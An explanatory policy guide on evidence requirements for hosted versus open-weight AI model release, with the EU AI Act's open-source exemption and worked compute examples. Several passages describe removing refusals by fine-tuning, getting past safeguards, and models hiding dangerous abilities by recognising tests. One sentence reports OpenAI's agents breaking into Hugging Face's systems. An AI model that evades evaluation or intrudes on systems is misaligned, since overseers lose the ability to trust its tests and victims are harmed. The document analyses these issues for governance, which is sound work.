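# What evidence AI policy requires before open-weight and hosted release

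## Hosted access, open weights and evidence for release

AI developers release models in two main ways. In hosted deployment, the developer keeps the model on servers it controls, and people use it through an application or a programming interface. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights for download, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the developer. Several governments now want evidence about a model's risks at or before release, but they don't always want the same evidence for both forms, and they disagree about which form should face stricter demands. Much of the disagreement is about how much control a developer still has over a model after release.

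### Weights and deployment modes

Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, the developer passes very large amounts of data through the model and keeps adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. The weights therefore contain what the model has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model, or train it further on new examples (fine-tuning), without the original training data. For this reason, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats access to the weights as the main concern for governance. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 independent experts. Copying its weights costs almost nothing. According to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed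 developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, the weights of Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model from July 2026, take up about 1.4 terabytes, which would fit on an ordinary external hard drive.

Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of access that runs from models nobody outside the company can use to models whose weights, data and code are all public. Some developers also use gated downloads, giving the weights only to applicants they approve. A model's place on the scale affects the developer's power to monitor use, refuse users, patch faults and withdraw the model.

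| Deployment mode | What users get | Monitor use | Refuse a user | Patch | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted application | A chat window or similar product | Yes | Yes | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes |
| API | A connection through which their own software sends requests | Yes, though the developer sees little of the final product | Yes | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes |
| API with fine-tuning | The same, plus a variant trained on their own examples that stays on the developer's servers | Yes | Yes | Yes, though a variant may behave differently from the original | Yes |
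| Gated download | A copy of the weights, after approval | No | Only before the download | Only if the recipient installs the new version | Only for later applicants |
| Open weights | A copy of the weights, for anyone | No | No | Only if the user installs the new version | The developer can close its own download page; other copies remain |
| Fully open release | Weights, training code and data, with no restrictions on use | No | No | As for open weights | As for open weights |

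Developers lose much of their control over a model at the first download, which is also where Zhang (2026) draws the boundary in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. A gated download is hard to place on either side of that boundary, because the developer chooses the recipients but then depends on every one of them to keep the file private. Licence terms do not restore much control. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes that their licence expressly prohibited. Sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers post their weights, can delete a harmful model. Bengio and colleagues think this is a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere.

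*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a scheme between hosted access and open weights. The developer publishes an encrypted model but keeps the sole ability to encrypt inputs for it, so every request still passes through the developer. So far the underlying cryptography has served mainly to protect private data, and using it to release models remains an open problem.

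A model can also be available through hosted access and as open weights at the same time. A developer that sells API access to a model whose weights it has published can ban a user from its own service, but that user can still download the weights or go to another host.

Many people call any downloadable model "open source", although most developers publish neither their training data nor their training code. The digital and technology ministers of the G7 tried to tidy up the vocabulary in their *Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language*, which they approved in Paris on 29 May 2026 and which reached the press in June. They define four tiers, all free of charge:

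- **Open Source AI with Open Data** comes with its weights, the code to run it, the training code and the full training data, under an open source licence.
- **Open Source AI** is the same, except that the developer may describe training data that it cannot legally or technically share.
- **Open Weights AI** comes with the weights and the code to run it, under an open source licence.
- **Weights Available AI** has the same components under a licence that restricts use, for instance by country or commercial purpose.

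The upper tiers are nearly empty. According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, the analyst Stephen O'Grady surveyed 68 models in May 2026 and found 40 that were not closed, 20 of them Open Weights AI and 20 Weights Available AI. The ministers' text is non-binding and contains no testing requirement. It also sorts models by licence and component, which matters more for legal compliance than for preventing misuse, because people outside the developer have the weights in all four tiers.

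### What counts as evidence

Most evidence about a model's dangers comes from capability tests, which measure what the model can do in a field such as biology or hacking. Zhang describes three methods. Software can give the model a fixed set of tasks and score its answers. Specialists can probe it by hand for dangerous help (red-teaming). In an uplift trial, researchers compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. Each method rests on an assumption about who the attacker is, and Zhang complains that developers often leave it unstated. For example, a trial with novices is poor evidence of what a state laboratory could do with the model.

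A safeguard test measures whether the protections around a model hold when people attack them. A host can combine several protections, such as refusal training, input and output filters, and account checks. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate, even though developers have made them more robust. For an open-weight release, the relevant results are those for protections built into the weights, because anyone who downloads the model can leave out the filters. Further training can also undo the refusals. A good result for the hosted version is therefore weak evidence about the downloadable one.

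Developers and regulators can also assess a release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that posed by existing models and other tools. Marginal risk depends on when a model is released, so the same weights could add a good deal of risk one year and almost none the next, after others have published something similar. Estimates need a shared baseline, which evaluators often find hard to establish.

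Developers usually report their results in a model card, their own account of the model's abilities, limits, tests and safeguards, which they publish with the model. In an outside audit, someone else examines the model, ideally before release. Two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did something close to this in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), carried out while the model was available only as a hosted service.

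None of this evidence proves that a model is safe. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In the same month, the developer Anthropic said that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that its hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, so a dangerous ability may stay hidden until after release. Regulators can require particular tests, which developers can complete, but requiring developers to demonstrate safety before open release might amount to a ban.

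### Duties, programmes and advice

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep documentation, though it exempts certain open-source models from some duties. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they govern and reduce risks. For the biological, chemical and cyber risks that Zhang studies, governments have so far mostly enforced transparency and seldom prescribed technical measures.

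The White House has a voluntary programme that reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, but it reportedly leaves out open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Companies' own safety policies are also voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. These policies can commit companies to little. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its most advanced models of the time with open weights and published no assessment of them against its own safety framework, which had not committed the company to publishing one.

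Advice carries no commitment. The G7 text is advice, and so is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI developed together as guidance for Z.AI and its peers. Some documents fall between these categories. Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but the Code is meant to help developers comply with the AI Act, which is binding, and a developer that declines to sign must still satisfy the Act by other means.

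### The case for a stricter standard and the case against

A developer that discovers a dangerous fault in a hosted model can patch the model or shut it down. After an open-weight release it can do neither for the copies already in circulation. The host's filters and monitoring don't cover those copies, and fine-tuning can remove the safeguards built into the model. This sometimes happens by accident, since Tse and colleagues report that even harmless training data can erode them. The developer therefore has to find faults before release that it could otherwise have found and corrected later. Tse and colleagues conclude that the capability levels that trigger extra precautions should be lower for open-weight models, a notable concession given that Z.AI publishes such models itself.

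However, open weights have large benefits, some of which could be lost under heavy requirements. Researchers can study a model's internals, hospitals and firms can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and small communities can adapt a model to languages that big developers neglect. If similar models are already available for download, withholding another may not protect anyone. Digital Trends reported that by late July 2026 about 50 companies, including OpenAI and Google, had signed a letter urging Washington not to place sweeping restrictions on downloadable models.

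Testing a model before publishing its weights only delays the benefits of openness, whereas a mistaken release cannot be undone, as Tse and colleagues point out. That favours at least some extra testing, provided the tests are ones a developer can finish and pass. The point about similar models is harder to answer for any single release. It weakens over a series of releases because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, each can add an acceptable amount of risk while the total grows substantially. Supporters of openness reply that open weights also help people defend against attacks. Hugging Face used Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. The Next Web also quotes a critic who thinks this benefit is overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware crew can.

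### How capable open-weight models are

Much of the argument about added risk depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated a lag of around three months in October 2025, so the gap in general ability has not obviously been closing.

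The lag in hacking ability, which matters more for misuse, seems somewhat longer. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI put the lag at 6 to 7 months, with GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model on its cyber index. The two organisations use different tests, so the later figure may not mean that the gap has widened again. A model that lags by half a year can still do harm. Later in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

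Kimi K3 drew the most attention of any open-weight release in the summer of 2026. Beijing-based Moonshot AI launched it as a hosted service on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot's own benchmarks placed it close to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, guessed that it had cut the gap with frontier models from a much-debated 6 to 9 months to perhaps 3 to 5. Government testers at UK AISI and CAISI saw a larger gap, finding K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models on cyber tasks, though The Decoder notes that it beat GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits. Moonshot had announced the date for the weights at launch, so the eleven days of hosted use look more like a publicity schedule than a staged release, in which the developer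 reviews the evidence before deciding whether to widen access.

K3 is also an example of how loosely people use the word "open". Its licence requires companies that sell access to language models and have annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. That makes it Weights Available AI on the G7 scale. K3 needs a server with many expensive processors, which limits who can run it. Tse and colleagues expect the misuse of models this large to come mainly from well-resourced actors, but cloud companies can host K3 for everyone else.

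How much risk K3 added depends on which models it is compared with. It was less capable of helping an attacker than the closed American models, but no host could cut off access to it. It was more capable than the open-weight models already in circulation and was available on much the same terms.

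## How to compare what a rule asks of each form of release

Moonshot released Kimi K3 twice, first as a hosted service and eleven days later as downloadable weights. To find out what a rule required of each release, a reader can go through the rule once for each form, with the same five questions:

1. Which act triggers the duty?
2. Which models does the rule cover?
3. What evidence must the developer produce?
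4. Who examines the evidence, and when?
5. What happens if the evidence falls short?

It's best to compare one duty at a time, because a single document can treat open-weight and hosted release alike for one duty and differently for another. The safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), uses the same wording on safety mitigations for both. But its commitment to protect a model from theft ends when the developer publishes the weights.

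### Working through the questions

A duty can begin when a developer trains a model, first offers it to the public in any form, or publishes the weights. The trigger matters most for a model that comes out in stages. Suppose a rule applies when a developer first makes a model available. A launch like K3's would trigger it on the first day, and the developer could submit test results for the hosted version. If the rule doesn't count the later publication of the weights as a new act, nobody has to review the evidence again before the developer loses control of the model. Tse and colleagues would close this gap by having developers re-test the affected parts of a model whenever the release mode changes. A model can also be open at one stage and closed at another, so the rule has to be read separately for each release. The US telecommunications agency NTIA gives the example of a company customising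 an open base model into a closed consumer product.

A rule's coverage can depend on training compute, measured ability, the licence or the developer's size. It can also depend on whether the duty applies to a model or to a system built from one, two things that *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) says policymakers conflate. The provider of a hosted chatbot has supplied both a model and a system. A developer that only publishes weights may have supplied just a model, in which case a duty on systems falls on whoever builds one.

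As evidence, a rule may require documents that describe the model, test results regardless of the outcome, or test results that meet a threshold. Only a threshold can stop a release because of what the tests found. The comparison should also cover which version of the model the developer must test. Tse and colleagues think a hosted model can be judged as its provider intends to run it, with refusal training and monitoring in place. They think an open-weight model should be judged by what a well-resourced outsider could get it to do through fine-tuning.

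*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft guidelines from CAISI's predecessor, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, suggests a way to cover both open-weight and hosted release. Developers would consider testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and inside the finished product. They would also look for the lowest level of access, from a limited API up to the weights, at which a red team achieves its goal. If the team succeeds through the API, the hosted service already has a problem, but if it succeeds only with the weights, the result counts mainly against open release.

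The examiner may be the developer, an outside evaluator or a government body. The timing of the examination matters more for open release than for hosting. A host can still act on a fault that the examiner finds a month after launch, so an examination deadline thirty days after release protects the public much better for a hosted model than for published weights.

The consequences of a shortfall can range from nothing to a fine or a ban on release. Some consequences work for only one form of release. Under the EU code, a developer whose model poses unacceptable risks must take measures that can include withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Withdrawal and recall achieve little once people have downloaded the weights.

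### The four results

Comparing the two sets of answers gives one of four results.

| Result | What the text does | Invented clause as an illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Asks more of open release | Adds a condition for published weights or sets a lower risk threshold for them | "Before publishing weights, developers must also test the model after fine-tuning." |
| Asks less of open release | Exempts published weights from something that hosted models must satisfy | "Developers must submit test results, except for models they offer for free download." |
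| Asks the same | Applies one wording to both, whether or not it mentions either | "Anyone who makes a model available to the public must test it first." |
| Does not address open release | Has a trigger or a scope that published weights fall outside, with no exemption | "Operators of online chat services must test the models they use." |

People easily confuse the last two results. A rule may never mention open weights and still cover them, because its general wording applies to anyone who makes a model available. An exemption also differs from a gap. Lawmakers who write an exemption have considered open release and chosen to require less of it. A gap may be deliberate too, but it may just mean that nobody thought about open weights.

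A rule can also be stricter for open release on some of the five questions and stricter for hosted release on others. For example, it might require fewer documents for an open release than for a hosted one, but require an outside review only for the open release. A single overall verdict would omit that difference, so the comparison should include a result for each question.

### Why identical wording can demand unequal proof

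These results cover only the wording of a duty. Even when the wording is the same for open-weight and hosted release, what a developer has to do and show to meet the duty can differ a great deal.

The EU code, for example, requires safety mitigations to be robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". To show that it meets this requirement, a host can point to the monitoring, rate limits and other controls listed in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The developer of an open-weight model has to rely mostly on what it has built into the weights.

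An open release also has to meet the requirement against more attackers. Tse and colleagues sort them into ordinary users with ready-made bypass tools, skilled developers who can fine-tune on a single machine, professional teams who can retrain the whole model, and well-resourced actors comparable to the original developer. An open release exposes the model to all of them at once. A professional team can also strip out the safeguards and post the result, so ordinary users can get an unsafe version without any skill. Evidence that ordinary users can't break the refusals themselves is therefore of little use for an open release. Customers with access to fine-tuning can sometimes override a hosted model's refusals too.

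Uncertainty widens the difference between the two forms of release. In its draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to consider leaving a margin of safety between the risk they estimate and the risk they expect in the real world, with a larger margin for more severe or less certain risks. Tse and colleagues say that estimates of the remaining risk are less certain for open-weight models, because nobody knows how well the safeguards will survive further training. A developer who follows this advice for both forms will therefore set a lower limit on estimated risk for the open release.

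Some duties may be impossible for open-weight developers to meet. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) give the example of a duty to ensure that a model's output is watermarked. A host can add the watermark on its own servers, but the methods they reviewed did not survive when the model was modified. They raise a similar objection to holding developers liable for what modified versions produce. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* makes the same objection to broad duties of "reasonable care" and duties to monitor use.

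The same requirement is occasionally easier to meet with an open release. The EU code requires developers to give independent evaluators adequate access to a model after it reaches the market. A developer that hosts its model has to arrange this access, while one that releases the weights can rely on the public download, which the code expressly accepts as one way to provide it. That developer may still have to supply a version with fewer safeguards.

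Bommasani and colleagues argue that rules with such uneven burdens are likely to hurt open developers without meaningfully reducing risk. They were writing in 2023, when Meta's Llama 2 was a leading open-weight model and evidence of added risk was thin, so their view of the risk needs fresh evidence. Their point about burdens has held up better. A simple way to check a rule is to ask whether a harmless model could pass it. A model that knows nothing useful about weapons can pass a test of whether it helps people build them, even with no filters, so the extra proof this test requires depends on how dangerous the model is. But an open-weight model cannot meet a watermarking duty that depends on controlling every copy, however harmless the model is, so that duty penalises openness itself.

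In the EU this is partly a legal question. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, explain that an EU measure must be suitable for its aim, necessary (no lighter measure would work equally well), and balanced (its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit). They add that regulators lack methods for deciding when requiring a particular evaluation meets this standard.

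### An invented example

The rule, model and figures in this example are invented. The rule requires a developer to show a government tester, before any public release, that harmful requests succeed less than 1% of the time under the safeguards that will remain in force. A developer wants to offer one model both as open weights and as a hosted service.

| Question | Hosted release | Open-weight release |
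|---|---|---|
| Triggering act | Opening the service to the public | Publishing the weights |
| Models covered | All general-purpose models | All general-purpose models |
| Evidence | Success rate with the refusal training and the provider's filters | Success rate with the refusal training alone |
| Examiner and timing | Government tester, before release | Government tester, before release |
| If it falls short | No release | No release |
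| Measured rate | 0.4%, a pass | 12%, a fail |

The rule requires that fewer than 10 of every 1,000 harmful requests succeed, whether the release is open or hosted. The model's own refusals let 120 through. The provider's filters stop 116 of these, so only four succeed on the hosted version. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filters, so the developer can't count the filters as evidence for the open release. To meet the rule for that release, the developer would have to reduce the 120 to fewer than 10 by changing the model itself.

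The two releases get different results because of the phrase "that will remain in force". If the wording were only "with the developer's safeguards", the developer could submit the 0.4% figure for both releases, and the tester would approve the weights because of filters that downloaders don't have to use. If the rule excluded filters in every case, both releases would fail at 12%, even though the host's filters work.

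Even the 12% may be too favourable, because it was measured on the weights as the developer published them. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples undid a model's safety training, and an attacker can get the model to write those examples itself. A careful rule would therefore specify whether refusals still count as "in force" when a downloader can remove them. If they don't, the tester needs to measure the success rate after fine-tuning, which could be far higher.

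The size of the test also matters. A rate of 0.4% could mean one success in 250 requests or four in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly 1%, which is too high to pass, a test of 250 requests would still produce at most one success about 29% of the time, while a test of 1,000 would produce at most four only about 3% of the time. The hosted version's pass is therefore convincing in the larger test but rather weak in the smaller one. The open version clearly fails in both.

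### Three common misreadings

**A model exempt from documentation requirements may still have to be tested.** Lawmakers often put documentation and testing in separate provisions, so an exemption from one may leave the other in force. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), the EU's open-source exemption generally lifts the duty to give technical documentation to companies that build on a model, but not for models with systemic risk. A reader should check which duties an exemption covers, and then whether the model had to be tested in the first place. A small model may fall outside a testing requirement because of its size, whatever its licence.

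A comparison of the two forms of release should record what the government requests separately from what it requires. The two are easily confused, as in one account of the White House's testing programme for closed models. Park, in *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review*, wrote that the framework "mandates a 30-day voluntary early access period" and went on to call this a requirement, but a developer can't be required to do something voluntary. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls the programme voluntary and notes that little is known about it. On that description, the government requests more evidence for hosted models than for open-weight ones, but the programme requires none for either.

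Verbs help readers tell whether a rule is binding, but readers also need to know the document's status. In the EU AI Act, as *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) shows, "shall" usually marks an obligation, "shall not" a prohibition and "may" a permission. The EU code uses "will", which sounds equally firm, but its commitments apply only to developers that sign it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft contains many commands, such as one to red-team safeguards, but all of them are voluntary, according to its opening line.

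If a rule doesn't address open release, a developer can publish weights without breaking it, but may still break another rule. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, points companies that deploy open-weight models to licence terms, intellectual property, privacy and security, none of which depends on a special law about weights. A rule may also cover open release without mentioning it. A US state law on frontier developers, for example, can apply to a developer that publishes weights through its general wording alone. A reader who finds no mention of open release should therefore recheck the rule's trigger and coverage before recording that the rule doesn't address it.

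## Working out whether the EU's open-source exemption applies

The EU AI Act asks less of some open-weight releases than of hosted ones, and it does so through an explicit exemption. Article 53(2) frees the providers of certain open-source models from two documentation duties, and Article 54(6) frees them from appointing a representative in the EU. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. To find out whether the exemption applies, a provider can work through five questions in order:

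1. Is the model a general-purpose AI model?
2. Does its licence count as free and open-source?
3. Are the weights, the architecture and information on usage public?
4. Does the provider make money from access to the model?
5. Does the model carry systemic risk?

The Act is brief on most of these, so the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they don't bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so wrongly claiming the exemption could lead to a large fine.

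### What the exemption removes

| Duty | Provision | Ordinary provider | Exempt provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including the testing process and evaluation results, for the authorities to request | Article 53(1)(a) | Yes | No |
| Give information to companies that build the model into their own AI systems | Article 53(1)(b) | Yes | No |
| Appoint an authorised representative in the EU, if based outside it | Article 54 | Yes | No |
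| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Article 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Article 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperate with the Commission and national authorities | Article 53(3) | Yes | Yes |

The first row matters most for evidence of safety. The provider of an ordinary hosted model must record how it tested the model and what it found, and give that record to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on request. An exempt provider doesn't have to do either. Neither provider has to reach a particular result, because the duty to evaluate and reduce serious risks applies only to systemic-risk models.

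According to the Act's recitals, the exemption exists because open models contribute to research and growth, and because a provider that publishes the weights, architecture and usage information has already been transparent. The European Commission says the two copyright duties still apply because an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data. The same reasoning could apply to test results, which can't be read off the weights, although anyone who has the weights can run their own tests.

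### Is it a general-purpose model?

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many different systems. Since this is hard to check, the European Commission says a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or generate images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly 10^23 FLOP.

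The Commission's consultation paper had suggested 10^22, according to a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure because several of the smaller models used to set it came from academic groups and research non-profits, which the Commission considered unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

The compute threshold can misclassify models in either direction. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not a general-purpose model if it can only transcribe speech, and a model below the threshold is still one if it is unusually versatile. Parameter count alone is also a poor guide. One of the Commission's reference models has only 600 million parameters, but training it on 36 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes) took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

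If the answer to this first question is no, none of the duties in the table apply, and the provider doesn't need an exemption.

### Is the licence free and open?

The European Commission looks for four rights. Anyone must be able to obtain the model, use it, modify it and pass it on, all without payment. A licence that withholds any one of these rights fails, and so does a licence with any of these terms:

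- a limit to research or non-commercial use
- a ban on redistributing the model or its components
- a user cap, such as a requirement for an extra licence above a certain number of monthly users
- a requirement for a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

The licence may require users to credit the developer and to distribute the model on the same or comparable terms.

Kimi K3 appears not to qualify for the exemption because its licence requires some companies to enter a separate agreement before any commercial use. If that reading is right, Moonshot can't claim the exemption for K3 regardless of how much compute it used, even though anyone can download the weights.

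A provider can take modest safety precautions with an open release without losing the exemption. The licence may prohibit uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the prohibition is proportionate and based on objective criteria that don't unfairly target particular users. The provider may also verify who is downloading the model, provided it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

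So the Commission's test doesn't quite match the G7's tiers. Most licences in the lowest tier, Weights Available AI, would probably fail the test because they restrict commercial use or use in particular countries. But a model could be in that tier because of a narrow safety restriction and still qualify for the EU exemption.

### Is enough information public, and is the model free?

To qualify for the exemption, the provider must publish the weights, information on the architecture and information on usage. The European Commission expects the usage information to cover at least the model's input and output formats, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into an AI system. Neither the training data nor the training code has to be public. The "limitations" could include known safety problems, but the Commission's guidelines don't require the results of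 any particular test.

The provider also can't make money from access to the model. The Commission counts several arrangements as monetisation besides a plain price:

- free use for academics combined with a charge for commercial use or for use above a certain scale
- paid support without which the model would not work
- exclusive hosting on the provider's own platform, if users must pay or see advertisements
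- collection of personal data as a condition of access, unless the provider uses the data strictly for security.

Developers can offer optional paid services without losing the exemption, as long as the model remains freely available without them. For example, a company can publish a model's weights and also sell API access to it, which is how many open-weight developers earn money. The Commission also accepts paid premium versions with advanced features, but doesn't explain whether the exemption covers a premium version whose weights stay private. The requirement to publish the weights suggests that it shouldn't.

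The order of release can affect whether the exemption applies. A model reaches the market, and the provider's duties begin, when the provider first makes it available in the EU in any form, including through an API. If a developer offers a paid hosted service first and publishes the weights later, the model isn't under an open licence when those duties begin. The provider then seems to need the full documentation until it publishes the weights, even if the gap is only eleven days, as it was with K3.

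### Does the model carry systemic risk?

A model that passes the first four questions still loses the exemption if it carries systemic risk. The European Commission confirms in its *General FAQ* that providers of such models must meet all the obligations whether or not the model is open-source.

A model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model as belonging to the class, even if its training took less compute than that.

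A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. In the notification, it may argue that the model is an exception to the systemic-risk classification. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason, whether they are a host's filters and monitoring or an open-weight developer's refusal training. The systemic-risk duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end, and an open model can then qualify for the exemption.

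The 10^25 figure refers to cumulative compute, meaning all the compute used to make the model more capable, from pre-training to fine-tuning. It includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data that the provider keeps private, even for discarded samples. It excludes evaluations, failed experiments whose results the provider discards, and the training of a larger "parent" model that the provider distils into a smaller one (by training the smaller model to imitate it).

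### Two worked examples

Training compute for a language model is roughly six operations for each parameter and each training token:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

This formula counts total parameters because the Commission gives it for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Counting only the active parameters adapts the formula to these models and is consistent with the Commission's more general method, which counts the operations that training performs.

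Suppose Model A has 32 billion active parameters and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens. Multiplying the two gives 6.4 × 10^23, and six times that is 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Model B has 100 billion active parameters and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, so the product is 3 × 10^24 and six times that is 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
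| Above 10^23 (general-purpose)? | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10^25 (presumed systemic risk)? | No | Yes |
| Open-source exemption | Available, if the other conditions hold | Not available, unless the Commission accepts that the model is an exception |
| One third of training compute | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Fallback figure for modifiers | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

Neither estimate is close to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, and an error of that size would put Model A at no more than 5 × 10^24 FLOP and Model B at no less than 1.3 × 10^25. Model A's developer should still track its compute, because any further training it does adds to the total. It could use about another 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.6 times what it has used so far, before reaching the threshold.

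The choice between active and total parameters can change the answer. If Model A is a mixture of experts with more than about 83 billion total parameters, using the total in the formula would put its estimated training compute above 10^25 FLOP. The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions, so Model A's developer should record which parameter count it used.

### What happens when someone modifies the model

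Someone who downloads a model and trains it further does not usually become a provider. The European Commission treats them as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For Model A, the limit is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, equivalent to training on about 6.7 trillion more tokens. For Model B, it is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 10 trillion tokens. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach such levels.

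A modifier who doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it has a lower limit, which is a third of the relevant threshold. That threshold is 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 10^23 FLOP for any other. The limit falls by roughly half for Model B and to about a fortieth for Model A, or about 174 billion tokens, which is a much more ordinary amount of further training. The exemption makes this problem more likely because an exempt developer doesn't have to document its training compute. The developer can prevent this by publishing the number of training tokens.

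A company that passes the limit with Model A becomes the provider of the modified model. Its duties cover only the modification and the new training data, and it can presumably claim the exemption if it meets the same conditions. A company that passes the limit with Model B becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model and must notify the Commission.

The one-third rule is poorly suited to the misuse that worries many people about open weights, because someone can remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it with far less compute than the threshold. The threshold is only an indication, so the Commission could still argue that the change significantly affected systemic risk.

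### How well compute tracks risk

One objection to both thresholds is that compute measures how much work went into a model, which is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but chose it largely because providers can estimate it fairly easily, often before training begins.

The rules for counting compute add to the problem because they let a developer who distils a small model from a very large one leave out the compute used to train the large one. The small model may then have much of the large model's ability but a low official compute figure. Conversely, a model slightly above 10^25 FLOP may be well behind the frontier by the time it is released.

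The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic-risk model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The open-source exemption then ends, and the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. If a model is above the threshold, its provider has the right to argue that it is an exception. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

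Designation only partly answers the objection, for two reasons. First, the Commission has to find that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and that standard rises as the frontier advances. An open-weight model half a year behind the frontier could do serious harm and still not meet the standard, at least on capabilities. Second, the duties start when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. If the weights are already public by then, the provider has to start assessing risks that it can no longer do much to contain.

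### Open-source systems and components

Articles 53 and 54 deal with models. The Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as a chatbot or a program for sorting job applications, and for the parts that go into them. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns that none of the open-source exemptions are "blank cheques".

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, with three exceptions. The Act still applies if someone places the system on the market or puts it into service as a high-risk system, if the system involves a practice banned by Article 5, or if it is subject to the transparency duties in Article 50, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The exemption covers only systems, so the developer of a general-purpose model can't use it to avoid the duties in Article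 53.

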